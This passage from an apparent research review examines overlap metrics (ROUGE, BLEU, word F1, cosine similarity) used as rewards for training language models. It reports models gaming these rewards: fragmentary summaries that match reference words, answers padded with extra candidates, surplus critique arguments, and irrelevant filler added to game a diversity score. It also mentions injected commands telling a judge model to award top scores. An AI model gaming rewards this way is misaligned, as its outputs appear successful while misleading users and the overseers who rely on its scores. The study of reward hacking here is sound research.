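One published example of these fragments comes from a summary of an article about a Formula One race in Bahrain that the driver Jenson Button failed to start. The ROUGE-trained model's summary opens with two sentences taken almost word for word from the article, and then continues: "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain. Lewis Hamilton has." It ends in single words between full stops. Its ROUGE-1 score was 50.00, against 41.58 for the imitation model's summary of the same article. According to the reference summary, Hamilton had out-qualified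 and finished ahead of Rosberg all season. Eight of the ten words in the first two fragments occur in that sentence of the reference, in the same order, which is what ROUGE-L rewards. But together the fragments credit Button with finishing ahead of Rosberg in a race he never started. The match is spurious, and it came from a model that had learned to collect matching words without forming sentences from them.

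The model exploited the reward, since training moved its outputs towards a kind of text that the imitation model wrote much less often. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of consecutive words, as a reward. They report, without figures, that the summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence. At test time, a rule stopped all the models from repeating any three-word sequence, which may have hidden cruder kinds of padding.

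Their repair was the mixed loss:

$$L_{mixed}=\gamma L_{RL}+(1-\gamma)L_{imitation},\qquad \gamma=0.9984$$

The tiny weight on imitation is misleading, because γ also has to compensate for the different sizes of the two losses. The mixed model kept about 1.4 of the 3.6 ROUGE-L points gained by training on ROUGE alone, and raters scored it highest of the three models. But the study did not ask them whether the summaries were true. In the Bahrain example, the mixed model wrote clean sentences but made the nonsensical claim that Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain".

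### Did the repair hold?

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, used the same news data with a different summariser. All their reinforcement learning runs mixed the reward with imitation, the arrangement that had worked two years earlier. With ROUGE-L as the reward, the summaries became close to unreadable anyway. Three English speakers rated the summaries of 50 articles:

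| Reward added to imitation | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and two question-answering scores, equal weights | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| The same three scores, weights fitted to human ratings | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

The ROUGE-trained summaries often began sensibly but became meaningless as they went on. Their ROUGE-2 score fell from 17.78 to 16.30 while ROUGE-L rose, so the model was matching more words in the right order but fewer adjacent word pairs. A fall in ROUGE-2 while ROUGE-L rises could be an easily computed warning sign, but not a dependable one, because ROUGE-2 rose slightly in the 2017 run that raters also disliked.

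This time the fix was a different reward. Scialom and colleagues create fill-in-the-blank questions by hiding each name in the article in turn, and a separate question-answering model tries to fill the blanks using only the summary. One score is the F1 between the model's answers and the hidden names, and the other is the probability the model assigns to the correct name. The scores reflect readability as well as content, because a summary made of fragments makes the questions harder to answer.

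The table makes the extent of ROUGE's damage look more certain than it is. The runs with question-answering scores used γ = 0.5, the better of two settings that Scialom and colleagues tried, but they do not state γ for the ROUGE run. If it was 0.9984, as in the earlier work, imitation had roughly 600 times less weight relative to the reward than in the question-answering runs, which alone could account for much of the difference. The runs in the last two rows are better matched because both used 0.5. Equal weighting raised ROUGE-L's share of the total weight from 23% to 33%, and readability fell by a full point. Scialom and colleagues blame ROUGE for the drop, but equal weighting also cut the share of the answer-probability score from 60% to 33%. That score tracked human ratings of readability better than any other automatic score they examined, so either change could explain the lower rating.

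### Choosing by ROUGE without training

A model that produces garbage when trained to maximise ROUGE has gamed the metric. Testing whether ROUGE also ranks ordinary summaries badly requires keeping the model fixed. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran such a test in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They took a model trained by imitation to summarise Reddit posts, sampled N summaries of each post, and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. Labellers then compared the chosen summaries with those written by the people who wrote the posts. This procedure, called best-of-N, cannot teach the model new kinds of output, although a large N will turn up rare ones.

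Stiennon and colleagues raised N as far as 2,048 and repeated the procedure with learned rewards, which are networks trained to predict which of two summaries a person will prefer. Selection by ROUGE reached its best quality sooner than selection by any of the learned rewards, and that best was substantially lower. Pushing further also did more harm. A best-of-N policy lies at a known KL divergence from the model it samples from:

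$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

At N = 2,048 this is about 6.6, while the final reinforcement learning policies were at 14 and 18. The figures are not quite comparable, because reinforcement learning moves the policy further for the same gain in reward. With the learned rewards, however, the two methods gave summaries of similar quality whenever they reached the same average reward. If that also holds for ROUGE, training on it would have given similarly disappointing results.

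ROUGE was a weak guide to summary quality, and it stopped being useful once the summaries had become good. When labellers chose between two summaries from imitation-trained models, ROUGE agreed with them about 57% of the time. When both summaries came from a model trained on human preferences, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the learned reward still agreed with the labellers 62% of the time.

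Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of the learned reward, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. People liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the reward was negatively correlated with their preferences. The learned reward's remaining errors were different in kind from those of an overlap measure. Given a reference summary and a copy with the participants' roles reversed, the larger of the two final versions scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. It did worse when a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, scoring the improved text higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred that text 76.4% of the time.

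Stiennon and colleagues also found a problem in the news data that the two earlier studies had used. Their labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary, rating them 6.23 and 5.54 respectively on a seven-point scale. The opening sentences' greater length explained most of that gap but not all of it. The researchers then read the 20 comparisons, out of 143, in which the reference scored furthest below the opening sentences. Ten of those references contained information missing from the article, probably because the news sites had written them as highlights to accompany a story. The share across the whole dataset must be lower, since these were the worst cases. Still, whenever a reference contains such a statement, an overlap reward encourages the model to invent it. A better similarity measure would not help, because the fault is in the reference itself.

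### Long answers to short questions

*ZeroSearch* offers much less evidence for the padded answers, only a remark about preliminary experiments. The model had been prompted to give just the answer, "without detailed illustrations", so the training worked against the instructions.

The paper defines exact match only where it describes how it grades the finished models, and that definition is strict. If the training reward followed the same rule, long answers could not have exploited it, and something else made them grow. It seems more likely that the reward was closer to a substring match, in which case the models gamed it by writing longer answers. Only the code for those early runs could show which rule the reward followed.

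The effect of switching to token-level F1 is also unknown. The developers report no answer lengths and no finished model trained on the old reward. They also trained the competing reinforcement learning methods on F1, to keep the comparison fair. The final results provide only indirect evidence. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the best of their models got 40.93% of answers right under strict exact match. An answer with a second candidate attached scores zero on that test, so about four in ten answers had no such padding. The other six in ten could be wrong, padded or both. F1 still rewards naming two candidates when the model is nearly undecided between them, as the calculation for lists showed.

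### Critiques that cover everything

An automatic judge trained only to choose between two answers can be right by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that when one 7-billion-parameter judge picked the better answer, the critique it wrote to justify the choice was flawed 44% of the time. The developers therefore added a reward for how closely the judge's critique resembles one written by a person. A second language model extracts the arguments from both critiques and matches them, so the score counts shared arguments rather than shared words. Recall is the share of the person's arguments that the judge also made.

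Before training, the developers tested these scores on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand as sound or flawed. With the strongest extraction model and all arguments included, recall gave the right verdict on 46 of the 49, and F1 on 42. When the extraction model kept only the core arguments, the two tied at 45. This test alone would have given a developer some reason to prefer recall. In training, however, recall led to the surplus of critiques described earlier, because an extra argument can raise recall but never lower it. The policy therefore exploited a reward that had been mostly accurate on ordinary outputs. The sample is tiny, though, and the test setup differed from the one used in training.

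The developers' remedy was to use F1 over core arguments and to add a correctness gate:

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{wrong choice}\\ 1+\lambda\cdot R_{critique} & \text{right choice}\end{cases}$$

Here R_critique is 1 if F1 exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bonus. (Output in an invalid format gets −1.) They give no figures for recall against F1 in training beyond the remark about reward hacking, but they did test the gate, using otherwise similar 7-billion-parameter judges on seven benchmarks:

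| Training reward | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choice, plus critique bonus when the choice is right | 0.634 |
| Choice, plus critique bonus regardless | 0.628 |
| Choice only | 0.616 |

The first mean is recalculated from the seven published scores; the paper gives it as 0.648. Using the recalculated mean, the gate adds only about half a percentage point, and the gated judge scored higher on five of the seven benchmarks. The critique bonus matters more, since even without the gate it beats training on the choice alone.

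The training curves support the gate somewhat more strongly. Without it, the judge's critiques stopped becoming more like the human ones late in training, and then became less like them. Noise is a likelier cause than reward hacking, which as usually defined would have raised the proxy. The developers had found that wrong choices almost always come with flawed critiques, so a bonus given for a wrong choice will usually reward a spurious match.

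Most of the 164,000 training pairs had no human critique, so another network was trained to predict the reward on those. Its accuracy declined as the judge changed, unless it was continually retrained on the judge's latest critiques.

### Paying answers to be different

The embeddings that supply cosine rewards can also be used to reward a model for giving varied answers to one prompt. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports two ways this went wrong.

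The simplest measure of variety is the average distance between pairs of answers. In a toy task, a model trained on this reward was asked to recommend a city to visit, and in most of 100 samples it recommended one of two large cities. This reward can score two repeated answers higher than four different ones. Suppose distance is one minus the cosine similarity, and the model gives four answers. If all four are unrelated, every cosine is 0 and the average distance is 1. If two answers are identical, and the other two are identical to each other but point in the opposite direction, four of the six pairs have distance 2 and the other two have distance 0, so the average is 8/6, or about 1.33.

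Their alternative uses a determinant. L is the table of cosines between all the answers in a group, I is the identity matrix, and the reward for variety grows with

$$\log\det(L+I)$$

In the example, the determinant is 16 for the four unrelated answers and 5 for the two opposed pairs, so the unrelated answers now correctly score higher. On the city task, the model trained with the determinant gave the most varied recommendations of the three models compared, while a model trained with ordinary GRPO kept naming the same city. The comparison was controlled, but the task was chosen to make the difference visible.

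The determinant was open to a different exploit. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they first combined it with an outcome reward for a correct final answer. The model learned to solve the problem, which secured the outcome reward, and then to add random or irrelevant text. For two answers whose embeddings have cosine c, the determinant is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}2 & c\\ c & 2\end{pmatrix}=4-c^2$$

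Two correct solutions to the same problem will usually be close in meaning. If the cosine similarity of their embeddings is 0.95, the determinant is about 3.1. Adding unrelated endings that lower the cosine to 0.5 raises the determinant to 3.75, even though the mathematics is the same. When every answer in a group is correct, they all get the same outcome reward, so only the variety term distinguishes them. A paragraph of filler can substantially change embeddings that barely change when a year is altered.

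The policy gamed this reward by adding irrelevant text while still getting the problems right, so accuracy figures alone would not have exposed it. The main account of this behavior is a remark without numbers, and it gives no indication of how common the filler was. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a learned reward model, which can lower a response's score for irrelevant text. With that change, the model solved 76.3% of problems with a single answer, against 76.8% for GRPO without the variety term. When the best of ten answers counted, it solved 91.2%, against 87.9%. The researchers list the need for a reward model as a limitation, since many reasoning tasks have only an outcome reward.

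## When does rewarding overlap work?

Overlap rewards have also produced models about as good as those trained on learned rewards. The strongest case is *BLEUBERI*, which used BLEU as the only reward to train models to follow general instructions, such as requests to write, edit or explain something.

Researchers first checked how often BLEU agreed with people's choices. They took 889 prompts, each with replies from two chatbots and a user's choice of the better one. They had several language models write reference answers to these prompts, then counted how often the reply with the higher BLEU score against these references was the one the user had chosen.

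| Way of choosing | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model | 60.9% |
| The longer reply | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Learned reward, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Learned reward, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the largest model, so the gap may be narrower. Choosing the longer reply gets 65.1%, so BLEU scores about nine points higher than that and the largest learned reward about twelve. BLEU also accounts for length through its brevity penalty, but neither the penalty nor the n-gram precision reached high agreement alone.

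ROUGE agreed with Stiennon and colleagues' labellers far less often, about 57% of the time. One likely reason is that the two chatbot replies usually came from different models and differed a lot, which made them easier to rank. The rollouts in a GRPO group all come from one policy, so ranking them with BLEU during training is harder.

### Training on BLEU alone

From a pool of 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, the developers picked the 5,000 on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, of at most 512 tokens, and GRPO scored them by BLEU against one reference from the dataset. People had written 45.2% of the references in the pool, and language models had written the rest. For comparison, the developers ran GRPO with the 8-billion-parameter learned reward and with random numbers as the reward. They also trained models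 to imitate the references directly. GPT-4.1 mini graded the results on four benchmarks, which gave these averages:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, imitation on the whole pool) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, learned reward | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitation, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
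| Imitation, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

The larger Qwen model gained 10.3 points when trained with BLEU as the reward and 11.6 with the learned reward. The smaller one gained 3.7 and 6.1, and Llama gained slightly more with BLEU. The faster of two BLEU programs scored an answer in about a fiftieth of the time the learned reward needed.

The last row weakens the practical argument for using BLEU as a reward. Anyone who can compute BLEU already has the references and could train on them by imitation. With the same number of training steps, imitation beat BLEU on both Qwen models and roughly tied with it on Llama. The developers note that the two methods can't be compared strictly fairly because they optimise in different ways. Still, the results are better evidence that BLEU can replace a learned reward than that reinforcement learning is needed.

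The developers knew that a model might exploit n-gram matching in ways an automatic grader would miss, so two of them compared 120 pairs of outputs from the 7-billion-parameter models without knowing which model had produced which. Neither had seen any outputs before. One rated the BLEU-trained model's output as better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. The second annotator preferred the learned-reward model's output in the remaining 47.5%, so if more than 5% of that annotator's verdicts were ties, they preferred the learned-reward model more often than the BLEU-trained one. The two annotators agreed only moderately well, with a kappa of 0.34 on the 63 pairs where both had a preference (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

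Even so, neither annotator's verdicts suggest a collapse in readability like the one ROUGE training caused in summarisation. The developers did find that the larger Qwen model began 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!", but fewer than 1% of the references contain that word, so it could hardly have raised the BLEU score. The model trained on the learned reward similarly began 35.2% of its answers with "Sure!".

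The BLEU-trained model also did well on a test of factual accuracy, which extracts claims from a long answer and checks them against web search results. It scored higher than the other two models on two sets of questions and about the same as the learned-reward model on the third. The test does not check whether an answer responds correctly to the question, so a model could score well and still get the decisive fact wrong.

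### Overlap as a bonus

Overlap can also supplement a reward for correct answers. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaPO*, trained three small models on mathematics problems with the reward

$$R=R_{correct}+w_1R_{format}+w_2\,\text{ROUGE-L}(\text{reasoning},\ \text{worked solution})$$

where R_correct is 1 or 0. ROUGE-L never exceeds 1, so with w₂ below 1 a right answer always outscores a wrong one in the same format. The bonus decides the order only among answers that are all right or all wrong. Those are the groups in which a reward for correctness alone gives GRPO no training signal.

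In such groups standard GRPO would turn even tiny differences in ROUGE-L into large advantages. Yuan and colleagues compute the advantage differently, by comparing each rollout with every other rollout in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}(R_i-R_j)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i-s_j}{\tau}\right)$$

Here, s is the log-probability the policy assigns to a rollout, σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and τ sets how steep the curve is. A small difference in reward therefore produces a small advantage, unless the developer adds a normalising step.

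On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 73.18% before training, 75.40% with GRPO and 76.49% with LambdaPO. On Phi-4-mini, the figures were 54.08%, 55.35% and 56.38%. These gains cannot establish that the ROUGE-L bonus helped, because LambdaPO also changed the advantage formula. Yuan and colleagues therefore compared training with and without the bonus, and report a "distinct performance gain" on the AIME mathematics contest. They show the gain in a bar chart but give no numbers in the text. This is thin evidence for the bonus, since AIME has only 30 problems a year and one problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

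### Matching the text itself

Cosine similarity worked as a reward in an experiment on a different kind of language model. In *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction*, Hwang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two models that compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer keeps a record of every token. At chosen points in a document, the model generates the next few tokens. The reward is the average cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for those tokens and its vectors for the tokens that actually came next, compared position by position without a separate text encoder.

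The table gives average scores on 12 long-input tasks. "Exact match" here means the share of positions where the model wrote the same token as the document.

| Further training | LaCT-760M | DeltaNet-1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction only | 13.5 | 15.7 |
| With exact-match reward | 16.6 | 16.5 |
| With cosine reward | 16.9 | 17.0 |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding whole continuations. Using cosine rather than exact match added only 0.3 and 0.5 points. Hwang and colleagues used exact match when they trained the model on the test prompt itself, because memorising the prompt accurately then mattered more than generalising from it.

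Rewarding overlap is safer here than in question answering because the model's task is to continue the document, and the document's next words are correct by definition. An equally good paraphrase may lose some reward, but a wrong continuation cannot get a perfect score.

### The same formula with a different yardstick

Word F1 can fail or succeed as a reward depending on which two texts it compares. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) tested two versions. The simpler one computes F1 between the instruction and the response. The other, their own method FLIP, gives a small language model only the response and asks it to infer the most plausible instruction for it. The reward is the F1 between the inferred instruction and the real one, so FLIP needs no reference answer.

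In the Arden example, the instruction is "When did Arden Mill close?" The correct response, "Arden Mill closed in 1931", shares two of the instruction's five words and gets a direct F1 of 0.4, while a response that repeats the question gets 1. Under FLIP, the small model would probably infer the original question from the correct response, which would then score 1. From "Arden Lodge closed in 1913", it would infer "When did Arden Lodge close?", which differs from the original question by one word and scores 0.8.

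Wang and colleagues sampled up to 16 responses to each instruction and kept the one with the highest reward. The first two rows below give accuracy in per cent, and the other two give quality scores on different scales.

| Benchmark | One sample | Best of 16 by direct F1 | Best of 16 by FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 23.67 | 22.33 | 27.13 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 54.00 | 52.33 | 62.50 |
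| AlpacaEval (user requests) | 2.96 | 3.15 | 3.80 |
| Human Interest (requests in 16 fields) | 29.99 | 24.71 | 31.51 |

On IFEval, direct F1 raised accuracy to 58.67% with two samples, but accuracy fell below the starting point as the number of samples grew. On Human Interest, every additional sample made the result worse. Drawing more samples produces more responses that repeat the instruction's words, and direct F1 selects them. FLIP avoids most of this problem because the inferred instruction depends on what the response is about.

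Wang and colleagues also kept the inference step and changed the formula that compares the two instructions. They measured how often each version picked the best of four responses, where chance is 25%, and averaged the results over four small Qwen3 models:

| Comparison of the two instructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word F1 | 37.4% |
| BERTScore (embeddings of individual words) | 36.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 35.2% |
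| BLEU | 34.9% |
| Similarity rating by Qwen3-32B | 31.8% |
| Similarity of whole-text embeddings | 27.7% |
| Similarity rating by the small model itself | 21.0% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that F1 did best because instructions are short and depend on exact names, dates and places. "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings but share no words. Responses also often answer a related request that is slightly too broad. In one of their examples, the real instruction asks for three causes of the French Revolution, while the inferred one asks for an overview with a focus on the causes. The two are close in meaning, but as worded in the paper, their F1 is only 0.53 once the articles are removed. These explanations come from reading examples, and F1's lead over BERTScore is small. On one of the four models, BERTScore was slightly ahead. The whole-text embeddings came from RoBERTa-Large,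 a general-purpose encoder, so one trained for sentence comparison might do better.

FLIP is much better at detecting irrelevant responses than false ones. Across 13 small models, it picked the best response 59.6% of the time when the alternatives were off topic, but only 27.9% of the time in the test of factual accuracy and 27.2% in mathematics. This may be because a false response can still lead back to the original question. In the Arden example, "Arden Mill closed in 1913" has the wrong year but would get full marks because it still leads back to "When did Arden Mill close?" FLIP can catch an error if the response fits a different question better. If a response names the panda as the animal that symbolises the United States, the inferred question may be about China.

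Training on FLIP did not bring back the copying problem. Wang and colleagues used FLIP as the reward for GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, with no KL penalty and with a 1.7-billion-parameter model inferring the instructions. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 62.3% to 64.6%, compared with 63.5% when the same small model graded responses directly. The share of responses that repeated the whole prompt word for word fell from 5.3% to 2.3%, while the share that paraphrased it barely changed.

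### Judges have weaknesses too

Replacing overlap with a judge does not remove the risk of rewarding bad answers. When Wang and colleagues asked the 13 small models to judge responses directly, the models picked the right one only 21.0% of the time with the best of three prompting methods. This was below chance, partly because many verdicts were unreadable or tied. When only valid verdicts were counted, accuracy was 34.3%, compared with 40.2% for FLIP.

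They then inserted attacks into bad responses. Some were commands to the judge to give the response the highest score, and the attack on FLIP was a paraphrase of the original instruction. FLIP remained more accurate than the judges. They did not test a verbatim copy of the instruction, which would be a stronger attack on FLIP but easy to detect.

Models trained specifically to provide rewards did far better than either approach. One with 0.6 billion parameters scored 58.0% on factual accuracy and 71.6% on mathematics. The scoring rules differed slightly, but not enough to explain the gaps. Its training used 26 million pairs of ranked responses, so FLIP and other overlap methods are most attractive where such data is unavailable.

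### Which conditions matter?

**Good references** help, but a more capable model does not always write better ones for this purpose. *BLEUBERI* tested this by training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 difficult prompts with references from different sources. The model scored 34.3 before this training.

| Source of references | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Original dataset | 45.3 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
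| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Gemini ranked highest of these models on a public leaderboard, but its references barely helped, while those from the small Llama model worked nearly as well as Claude's. Length probably explains much of this. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, and the policy could write at most 512. With a 670-token reference, BLEU's brevity penalty multiplies the score of a 500-token answer by about 0.71 and that of a 300-token answer by about 0.29, so a policy can sometimes gain more reward by writing longer answers than by writing better ones. In the developers' comparison with users' choices, BLEU also agreed with people less when the reference and the replies differed greatly in length. Nobody has tested Gemini references cut to a suitable length, so this explanation is an inference.

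Adding references does not guarantee a better model either. Using five references raised BLEU's agreement with users, but a model trained on five scored 44.2, slightly below the 45.3 for a model trained on the original dataset's single references.

Rewarding overlap may plausibly work for **long outputs**, but the experiments have not properly tested this. In a long answer, many words reflect whether the model followed the requested format and covered the topic, so overlap can measure more. FLIP's advantage over judges was largest on long responses, but FLIP does not compare the response with a reference. Hwang and colleagues found the opposite for their cosine reward, which gave better results up to continuations of five tokens and worse ones at seven. A single wrong word also lowers the reward less in a longer answer, as the calculation for twenty-word references showed, so a reward may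 improve long answers in general while doing little to correct their facts.

**Limited optimisation** has better support. Scores fell under direct F1, which shows that searching harder can ruin a weak reward, as it did with ROUGE. The evidence for BLEU is only suggestive. When training went from 1,000 to 5,000 prompts, the larger Qwen model's score slipped from 45.3 to 44.6 with BLEU as the reward but rose from 44.1 to 45.9 with the learned reward. These differences are small, and the larger set also contained easier prompts.

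BLEU can be a useful reward even when a question has many acceptable wordings. It agreed poorly with people on mathematics, where the same solution can take many forms, but it did well on writing, which allows the most freedom. On creative tasks, the BLEU-trained Qwen model scored 66.7 and the learned-reward model 67.2. BLEU only has to rank one policy's attempts roughly in order of quality, which it can do without giving every good answer a high score. Presumably, this works when better attempts share more phrases and formatting with the reference, and fails when quality depends on one number.

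The best-tested condition is **a starting model with much to learn**. Training the larger Qwen model on the 1,000 prompts where its initial BLEU scores were lowest raised its benchmark average from 34.3 to 45.3. Training on random prompts gave 40.7, and training on easy prompts gave 33.4, slightly worse than no training. Low initial scores often meant obvious failures. For example, when asked for headlines about renewable energy, the untrained model produced a programming exercise about baskets of fruit. BLEU can easily distinguish such an answer from a relevant one. Training with the learned reward depended less on this selection, giving 45.9 with the prompts that scored lowest on BLEU and 45.8 with those that scored lowest on the learned reward itself. In summarisation, ROUGE similarly stopped being useful once the summaries were good.

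## What changes when the reward depends on finding the right evidence?

To answer a question about a long document, a model has to find the relevant passages and then work out the answer from them. Rewarding only the answer trains the model to find those passages only indirectly. Chen and colleagues argue that this indirect signal nearly vanishes when an answer needs several passages, so they also reward the choice of passages. Other researchers reward quotations from the evidence, or edits to a running set of notes. All of these experiments are text-only, and their rewards depend on what the model writes, not on where its attention falls.

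### Why a reward for the answer may teach little about evidence

Chen and colleagues cut the document X into numbered chunks and treat the policy as doing two things in turn. Given a question Q, it selects a set of chunks Z, then writes an answer y:

$$\pi(y,Z\mid X,Q)=\pi(Z\mid X,Q)\cdot\pi(y\mid X,Q,Z)$$

Let G be the set of gold chunks. They assume that the average answer reward is a fixed baseline plus f(Z ∩ G), where f depends only on which gold chunks the model selected and never falls when it selects another. Each chunk j has an adjustable score s_j that raises its probability of selection p_j, and z_j is 1 if the model selects it and 0 if not. The gradient, meaning the rate at which the average reward rises with s_j, is then

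$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r_{ans}]}{\partial s_j}=\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(Z\cap G),z_j\big)=p_j(1-p_j)\Big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[f\mid z_j=0]\Big)$$

The large bracket is how much selecting chunk j changes the reward. If a right answer requires every gold chunk, selecting one helps only when the model has also selected all the others.

One of their training questions asks why a fictional people died out despite winning a naval battle, and its answer draws on four chunks out of 64. Suppose the policy selects each of the four independently with probability 0.1, and the answer reward rises by 1 only if it selects all four. For any one chunk, the policy selects the other three together one time in a thousand, so the gradient for that chunk is 0.09 × 0.001 = 0.00009. A reward of 1 for each gold chunk selected would give a gradient of 0.09, a thousand times larger.

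The argument doesn't affect the Arden question, which needs only one sentence. No other chunks have to be selected, so the extra factor is 1. The proof is meant to cover policies whose chunk selections are correlated, but one of its steps holds only when they are independent. If a policy selects two required chunks together with probability 0.1 and otherwise selects neither, the gradient is 0.09, ten times the proof's upper bound. A model that lists related chunks one after another is probably closer to this case than to independence, so the signal may fade more slowly than the theory predicts.

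The proof's version of GRPO also leaves out the division by the standard deviation. That division enlarges the update after a rare success, but it doesn't help a group with no successes, and in the four-chunk example only about one in 1,250 groups of eight rollouts would contain a complete set. In practice, when Chen and colleagues trained on the answer alone, the share of gold chunks the model listed soon stopped rising.

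### Rewarding the choice of chunks

Their remedy has the model list chunk numbers before it answers. It adds a second reward to the answer reward r_ans, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one in the example below:

$$r_{ctx}=\eta\,F_\beta(Z,G)+(1-\eta)\,r_{ans}\,F_\beta(Z,G)$$

F_β is the recall-weighted score introduced earlier, with β = 2, and η is 0.1. The second term counts only when the answer is correct, so a wrong answer still receives a tenth of F_β from the first term.

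If each sentence of the Arden example is a chunk, selecting both gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so F₂ is 5 × 0.5/(4 × 0.5 + 1) = 0.83. The totals, including the answer reward, are:

| Chunks selected | F₂ | Total, right answer | Total, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Mill and Lodge | 0.83 | 1.83 | 0.08 |
| Lodge | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

A wrong answer can never outscore a right one under this reward, although it can under F1 against a reference answer. A right answer that cites only the Lodge still earns 1.00, so a lucky guess still gets the main reward without the bonus.

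Using a small nonzero η matters most when every rollout in a group is wrong, since the rewards in the last column still differ across the three selections. After normalisation, even the gap between 0.10 and 0.08 produces full-sized advantages. Setting η to 0 would remove this signal, while setting it to 1 would give a wrong answer that cites the Mill a reward of 1.00, the same as a right answer that cites the Lodge. Chen and colleagues tried a range of η values on two models and got the best results at 0.1.

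This reward encourages listing candidates, as F1 does when references are short. If one of k chunks is the gold evidence and the policy cannot identify it, naming one chunk earns an average F₂ of 1/k, while naming all of them earns 5/(k + 4). With two chunks, naming one earns an average of 0.50 and naming both earns 0.83. Naming both would earn only 0.67 under F1, so F₂ gives a stronger incentive to hedge. The bias is partly deliberate, since a missing chunk can make the question unanswerable, while a surplus one only makes it harder.

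Because the reward includes precision, selecting all 64 chunks when four are gold scores only 0.25. Raising β above 2 made the trained models select too much irrelevant text, and their benchmark scores fell.

### How much did it help?

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 46,000 questions, once with the answer reward and once with both rewards. They tested the models on RULER-QA (synthetic questions that combine several facts), LongBench v2 (multiple-choice questions about real documents) and LongReason (synthetic multiple-choice questions). All figures are accuracy in per cent.

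| Model | Reward | RULER-QA | LongBench v2 | LongReason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer | 67.8 | 32.4 | 49.6 |
| | Answer and chunks | 80.3 | 36.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answer | 66.9 | 32.4 | 69.3 |
| | Answer and chunks | 78.7 | 38.6 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Answer | 73.2 | 39.8 | 72.3 |
| | Answer and chunks | 88.9 | 46.5 | 78.4 |

The chunk reward added 12 to 16 points on RULER-QA and 4 to 7 points on real documents. With the answer reward alone, the 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on all three tests than it had before training.

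Finding evidence was not enough by itself. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on F₂ alone made it good at listing gold chunks, and its LongBench v2 score rose quickly but later declined because nothing trained the model to answer correctly. The quality of the questions also mattered. Training on the best-rated synthetic questions gave a LongBench v2 score of 38.6, compared with 34.8 for the worst-rated. That 3.8-point difference is more than half of what the chunk reward added for the same model.

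Gao and Marttinen (2026) found a much smaller benefit in *MAVEN*. As a baseline for their own method, they trained three models with the answer reward plus an F1 score between selected and gold chunks. On LongBench v2, this beat the answer reward alone by 1.0, 1.3 and 1.1 points. One of the three models was Llama-3.1-8B, for which Chen and colleagues report a gain of 3.8. The recipes differed, since Gao and Marttinen used 9,000 questions and weighted precision and recall equally. Researchers also seldom tune a baseline as carefully as their own method. Both studies found that rewarding the selection of the right chunks helps, but the size of the benefit evidently depends on the recipe.

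### Quotations with a known position

Chunk numbers locate evidence only coarsely, because a chunk can run to a thousand tokens when only one sentence matters. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, reward quotations instead. They first tested whether models could look up a value in a long table. Given the key, Llama-3.1-8B found the value 80.6% of the time on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. When it first had to solve a mathematics problem to work out the key, it succeeded 27.1% of the time. Even in cases where it had solved the problem, and the researchers inserted the right key and the beginning of the table entry into its reasoning, it went on to copy the value correctly only 40.7% of the time.

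They therefore made exact copying compulsory. The model can emit a marker that opens a quotation, after which the decoder allows only tokens that continue some passage of the input or of the earlier output. The model chooses what to quote but cannot misquote. Every quotation thus has a position, and the program computes F1 from the number of characters that a quotation s and a gold passage g have in common:

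$$F_1(g,s)=\frac{2\cdot\text{length of the shared stretch}}{\text{length of }g+\text{length of }s}$$

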